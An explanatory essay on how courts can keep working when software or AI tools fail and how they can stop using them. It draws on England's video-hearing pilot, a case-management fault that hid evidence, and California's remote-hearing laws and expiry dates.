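A court that relies on software needs a way to keep working when the software fails and a way to stop using the software if it keeps failing. England's courts have faced both problems. When their purpose-built video service broke down before the pandemic, everyone involved noticed, and staff moved some of the hearings into a courtroom on the same date. A later fault in case-management software hid documents for years, and managers who knew about it did not tell the judges.

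### Hearings that would not start

Between March 2019 and March 2020, HMCTS piloted a video service it had designed for court hearings. Rossner and McCurdy (2020), in *Video Hearings Process Evaluation (Phase 2)*, observed 23 of the pilot hearings for the London School of Economics. Technical faults prevented six from starting, nine started 5 to 15 minutes late, and eight started on time. Of the 17 that started, only two had to pause while staff restarted the platform. HMCTS recorded a similar failure rate, with 38 of 55 attempted hearings completed.

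Those 55 do not include urgent family injunctions, a separate group in which 53 of 55 cases went ahead by video. Applicants joined from solicitors' offices whose equipment HMCTS had already checked, which probably helped. These hearings were also simpler, with only one side present and an average length of eight minutes.

Staff in the pilot fixed the date of each hearing before deciding whether to hold it by video, so if someone failed the equipment check, the hearing went ahead in person on the same date. This was a sensible fallback, but late failures were harder to recover from. In autumn 2019 HMCTS removed the old version of the platform before the new one was working, and the outage disrupted 15 hearings. Only four kept their date by moving to a courtroom. Most of the others had to wait for a new date or move to another court, and one settled after a second video attempt also failed.

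In two tax cases someone could not log on, and staff tried for 45 minutes or more before giving up. All nine hearings that recovered from a slow start did so within 15 minutes, so a court could reasonably switch to its fallback procedure at that point.

HMCTS announced the results in *Evaluation of court and tribunal video hearings process published*, describing the service as "convenient, robust and easy to use". The people interviewed mostly found it convenient and easy to use, but "robust" overstates its reliability, since it failed to start about a quarter of the observed hearings.

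### The emergency platform that stayed

For its emergency response in 2020, HMCTS used existing products rather than this service. It relied mainly on the Cloud Video Platform, which lacked the same support for users. Goodwin (2025), in *Witness Statement of His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service*, dates the start of the platform's rollout in civil and family courts to 14 April 2020, three months earlier than Baksi does. By the end of March 2021 HMCTS had installed it in 782 courtrooms, and it recruited 1,600 staff to help run remote hearings.

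Choosing the emergency platform over the tested service was understandable, because the tested service had handled only 91 hearings in a year, and all except the urgent injunctions took about 12 to 16 weeks to arrange. But the emergency platform proved hard to replace. HMCTS planned to switch to the purpose-built service during 2022, according to UKAuthority. In January 2024 HMCTS's *Looking at the future of remote hearings* (2024) confirmed that the emergency platform was still in use, and Legal Futures' *Bespoke remote hearings platform to go national in autumn* reported that only a small number of courts and tribunals had the new platform. Both platforms were running that September. The Ministry of Justice's procurement notice *UK2* (2025), dated 31 December, shows that HMCTS was still exploring what video products were available.

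A court that adopts an AI tool as a stopgap should expect to have it for years. It should negotiate the contract and plan the checks on that basis, even if a better tool is supposedly on its way.

### The fault that hid evidence

In 2018 HMCTS introduced case-management software that stores evidence and tracks cases in civil courts, family courts and tribunals. A fault sometimes hid documents, such as medical records, from people who opened a case file. Technical staff gave warnings from 2019, according to a leaked internal report described in the BBC's *Courts service 'covered up' IT bug that caused evidence to go missing*. The Law Gazette reports that the technical problems occurred between 2020 and January 2025. HMCTS has said that it identified the fault in 2023 and applied the final fix more than a year later, in January 2025.

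A March 2024 briefing for HMCTS's chief executive recorded that staff had at first rated the risk as high and an effect on case outcomes as "very likely". But management did not tell judges or lawyers, because it thought doing so would be "more likely to cause more harm than good". Alex Chalk, the justice secretary during HMCTS's first review, says nobody told him either. The public found out from the BBC in August 2025.

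That first review covered three months of benefit appeals. HMCTS identified 609 cases with possible problems, examined 109 and found one where the effect was potentially significant. It then classed the risk as low and stopped checking. At that rate, the 500 unexamined cases would have included four or five more. An employee's whistleblowing complaint led to the internal report of November 2024, which concluded that nobody knew how much data the fault had affected.

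HMCTS argued that parties had their own copies of the documents and that someone would notice any gap at the hearing. This argument is less convincing in benefit appeals than in child protection cases, where the local authority's lawyers usually prepare a separate set of papers. A benefit claimant without a lawyer may not know that the judge cannot see her medical records.

In September 2025 the courts minister told Parliament there was no evidence of any effect on outcomes. A month later, *Social Security and Child Support Tribunal* (Sackman, 2025) reported that a review of 455 potentially affected cases had found one in which a missing document could have changed the result. HMCTS told the parties they could ask for a new hearing and was extending its checks to about 700,000 cases.

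The Independent calculated that about 1,500 people or families would have a doubtful decision if a similar ratio held across all those cases. The sample can't support that estimate because its 455 cases had already been identified as potentially affected. Even for such cases, finding one in 455 is consistent with a true rate between about one in 18,000 and one in 80.

Other court systems in England have had similar trouble. The BBC's sources said a separate fault had removed more than 4,000 documents from hundreds of family cases, including child protection cases. The *Crown Court Data Quality update* found closed cases recorded as open and open cases recorded as closed. One cause was that staff could type a result as free text, which the system did not count as final. A listing tool that relied on those records might try to schedule cases that had already ended.

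### Three kinds of failure

An AI tool can fail in three ways, and each needs a different fallback.

| Failure | Example | Fallback | What the court needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool stops | Transcription cuts out during a hearing | A manual method | Staff who still practice it, and a rule for when to switch |
| The tool is wrong and someone notices | A lawyer spots a missing "not" | Correction from the original | The audio or file, unaltered and linked to the tool's output |
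| The tool is wrong and nobody notices | A triage tool passes debt claims filed too late | Random checks, then reopening every affected case | A log of which cases each version of the tool handled |

If a transcription tool stops, the hearing can continue as long as a separate recorder is running. The recorder should not depend on the same network or supplier, because an outage or a cyberattack could disable both. If a triage tool stops, staff should first check the new filings for anything urgent, such as a request for protection from violence. The rest can wait briefly while staff get organized.

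When someone notices an error, the court needs the original to determine what is correct. A correction should add to the record without deleting anything, but the Mississippi court removed its flawed order from the docket.

A reported error may be the first sign of many others, and the court can find them only if it knows which version of the tool processed which files.

Courts in England and Wales have already used random checks to find hidden errors in a different setting. During the pandemic, magistrates handled many prosecutions for breaking COVID-19 rules on paper, with one magistrate and a legal adviser reading the file. Some of the charges were legally defective. From March 2021, auditors in Wales reviewed 104 cases and found errors in eight. Staff had already caught most of these, and the courts reopened the rest under a law that lets magistrates correct mistakes. In a later sample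 of just over 300 cases across England and Wales, 15% contained errors by the police or the court. Managers now review random samples of all kinds of criminal case in the magistrates' courts. Goodwin concedes that HMCTS could have put stronger checks in place sooner.

When technical staff noticed the hidden-evidence fault, it moved from the third kind of failure to the second, but only inside HMCTS. Judges could not ask for missing documents because they did not know any were missing. A court should treat an error as noticed only once the judge and the parties in the affected case know about it.

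### How the manual method disappears

A court usually loses its fallback gradually, rather than by deciding to abolish it. It installs transcription software, and when a court reporter retires, it leaves the post empty because the software is working well enough. A court that starts with ten reporters and loses two a year has four after three years. If it then finds that the software garbles testimony, it can cover only four courtrooms, and training new reporters may take years. The outside firms that used to type transcripts may have closed or moved to other work. The court may then keep a tool it knows to be faulty because withdrawing it would be worse.

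Skills can fade even if the staff stay. A clerk who has accepted a tool's sorting for two years may be slow at doing it herself, and a new clerk may never have learned. Human help for the public can fade too. In the English pilot, a member of staff called each participant beforehand to test the equipment and practice joining, and users rated these calls very highly. In November 2019 HMCTS replaced most of them with an automated test, because the calls were impractical for large numbers of hearings. Rossner and McCurdy could not interview anyone who had used the automated test, so they could not tell whether it worked as well.

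California law preserves a human safeguard by requiring the official court reporter to be physically present in the courtroom for remote criminal proceedings, according to the California Senate's *SB 99 analysis*. The rule protects the job but can't ensure there are enough people to fill it, as the state's shortage of reporters shows. A court that uses AI needs to set a minimum number of trained staff and pay to keep them.

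### Staffing a backup for one registry

Suppose a court registry receives 40 filings a day. With a triage tool, a clerk needs 6 minutes for each, or 4 hours a day. By hand, each takes 15 minutes, or 10 hours a day. A clerk can spend 5 hours a day on this work, so the registry needs one clerk when the tool is running and two when it is not.

Suppose a court receives 40 filings a day and only one clerk knows the manual method. If she can process 20 a day during an outage, 200 filings will be waiting after ten working days. Once the tool returns, she has one spare hour a day, enough for 10 old filings, so clearing the backlog takes another four weeks.

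Training two clerks isn't enough either, because one may be ill. HMCTS assumed staff absences of 15% to 20% in its pandemic plans. If each clerk has a 15% chance of being away, independently of the others, two trained clerks are both at work 72% of the time. With three, at least two are at work 94% of the time. The 94% figure would be lower in an epidemic, when clerks tend to be absent at the same time.

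The three clerks also have to practice sorting filings by hand. Each could sort ten twice a month, without seeing the tool's output. That comes to 60 filings at 9 extra minutes each, or 9 hours a month. The tool saves about 120 hours a month, so practice would take less than a tenth of that time. It would also give the court 60 independent decisions a month to compare with the tool's, which may reveal errors nobody had noticed.

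The two extra clerks can do other work most of the time, but their managers have to agree in advance to release them. The court should also ask who outside the building a fallback would burden. After a cyberattack on England's Legal Aid Agency, the contingency measures created additional unpaid work for legal aid providers, according to a parliamentary letter summarized by Beyond the Vote (2026).

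### Who can stop a tool, and when

The court should set its error limits before launch, before anyone has staked their reputation on the tool. Suppose the registry will accept serious defects in 1% of the files the tool has passed. Each month it checks 100 of those files at random and pauses the tool if it finds four or more with defects. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of a needless pause is about 2% in any month and 20% over a year. If the rate has risen to 5%, the chance of a pause is 74% in the first month and 93% within two. Some errors, such as invented testimony in a certified transcript, should trigger a pause even if they are found only once.

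California already has rules like this for remote hearings on involuntary psychiatric treatment and similar matters. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 174* (2026), the judge must end remote participation and postpone the hearing if certain problems can't be resolved, such as a reporter who cannot capture every word, a person who cannot follow the hearing, or the lack of a confidential line to a lawyer. Because delay can also harm someone who is detained, the judge cannot postpone the hearing past legal time limits unless that person agrees.

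One named person, with a deputy, should have the power to stop an AI tool the same day without asking the vendor or the project team. The National Center for State Courts' guide *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025) recommends a committee to authorize projects and monitor compliance. A committee is well suited to decide whether to restart a tool, but it may not meet for weeks. The guide's five-stage AI lifecycle runs from identifying a need to feedback after the project and has no stage for withdrawal.

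This person should not be responsible for making the tool succeed. In England, the agency that ran the faulty software also decided how far to investigate it and whether to tell the judges. Staff who report faults also need protection. California forbids its trial courts from retaliating against court reporters who tell a judge that technology is interfering with the record. A court could extend that rule to clerks and interpreters who work with AI.

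When a court plans to withdraw a tool, it should tell users the date and what they need to do. Before Ireland changed its video platform on 30 March 2026, the Courts Service's *Upgrade to Remote Court Platform* warned users that old links would stop working and advised them to test their devices. After an error, the court also has to notify people whose cases have closed. The notice should explain what went wrong, which dates were affected, and how to have a file checked for free. If the court knows that an error probably affected the result, it should reopen the case without waiting for an application, where the law allows, because many self-represented litigants will not make one.

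HMCTS worried that telling people about the fault would do more harm than good. A letter to 700,000 people about a rare fault would frighten many whose cases were unaffected, and their applications could delay other appeals. But HMCTS could easily have told judges and lawyers about the fault, and written first to the parties in the 609 cases it had identified. Parallel Parliament reports that ministers have since asked HMCTS to strengthen its rules on telling users about technical problems. In December 2025, HMCTS presented a strategy for adopting AI, so those rules should cover AI tools too.

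### Whether expiry dates work

An expiry date is meant to make somebody decide whether to keep a tool, even if the tool has not exceeded an error limit. California's law on remote criminal hearings, for example, was due to lapse at the end of 2023. PPIC had found fewer convictions under remote hearing policies, and wrote that policymakers would have to decide before then whether such effects were desirable.

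The law was due to lapse after 2023, but the legislature has repeatedly extended it. One bill would have moved the expiration date to January 1, 2028, but lawmakers settled on January 1, 2025, according to the California Senate's *SB 92 analysis*. The date later moved to 2027. On June 29, 2026, the governor signed Senate Bill 174, which moved it to January 1, 2032.

The dates forced lawmakers to vote, and they did not always vote yes. A 2022 bill to extend the state's separate law on remote civil hearings to 2026 failed on the Senate floor, according to the California Senate's *SB 22 (Umberg)* (2023). But lawmakers passed an extension the following year, before the law lapsed.

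There is less evidence that the deadlines led to a proper evaluation. The state's courts reported that 96% of people who took a survey after a remote hearing had a positive experience (CalMatters, 2024). Such surveys miss anyone who could not connect, and they don't measure convictions or sentences. The 2026 extension was part of a budget bill that also postponed a deadline for public lactation rooms in courthouses. The extension continues annual reports on technology problems in remote proceedings, but these reports could all be reassuring even if conviction rates had changed.

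In England, courts stopped adding one type of civil case to the video pilot because a rule had expired, not because anyone had decided the service was unsafe. The rule allowing courts to list these cases in the pilot ran out on 30 November 2019, and its replacement took effect only on 2 March 2020. In between, staff moved cases still in preparation to ordinary hearings. The courts lost no hearings because they still had the courtrooms and staff to hold them.

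For an AI tool, a court could set an expiry date two years after launch and require an independent evaluation six months before that date. The evaluation should cover case outcomes as well as faults and staff time, and the people who decide on renewal should vote on the tool separately from the budget. If they do not renew it, the court must stop using it, so the court should test before launch, and every year after, whether it can manage without the tool by switching it off for a week in one courtroom or registry.
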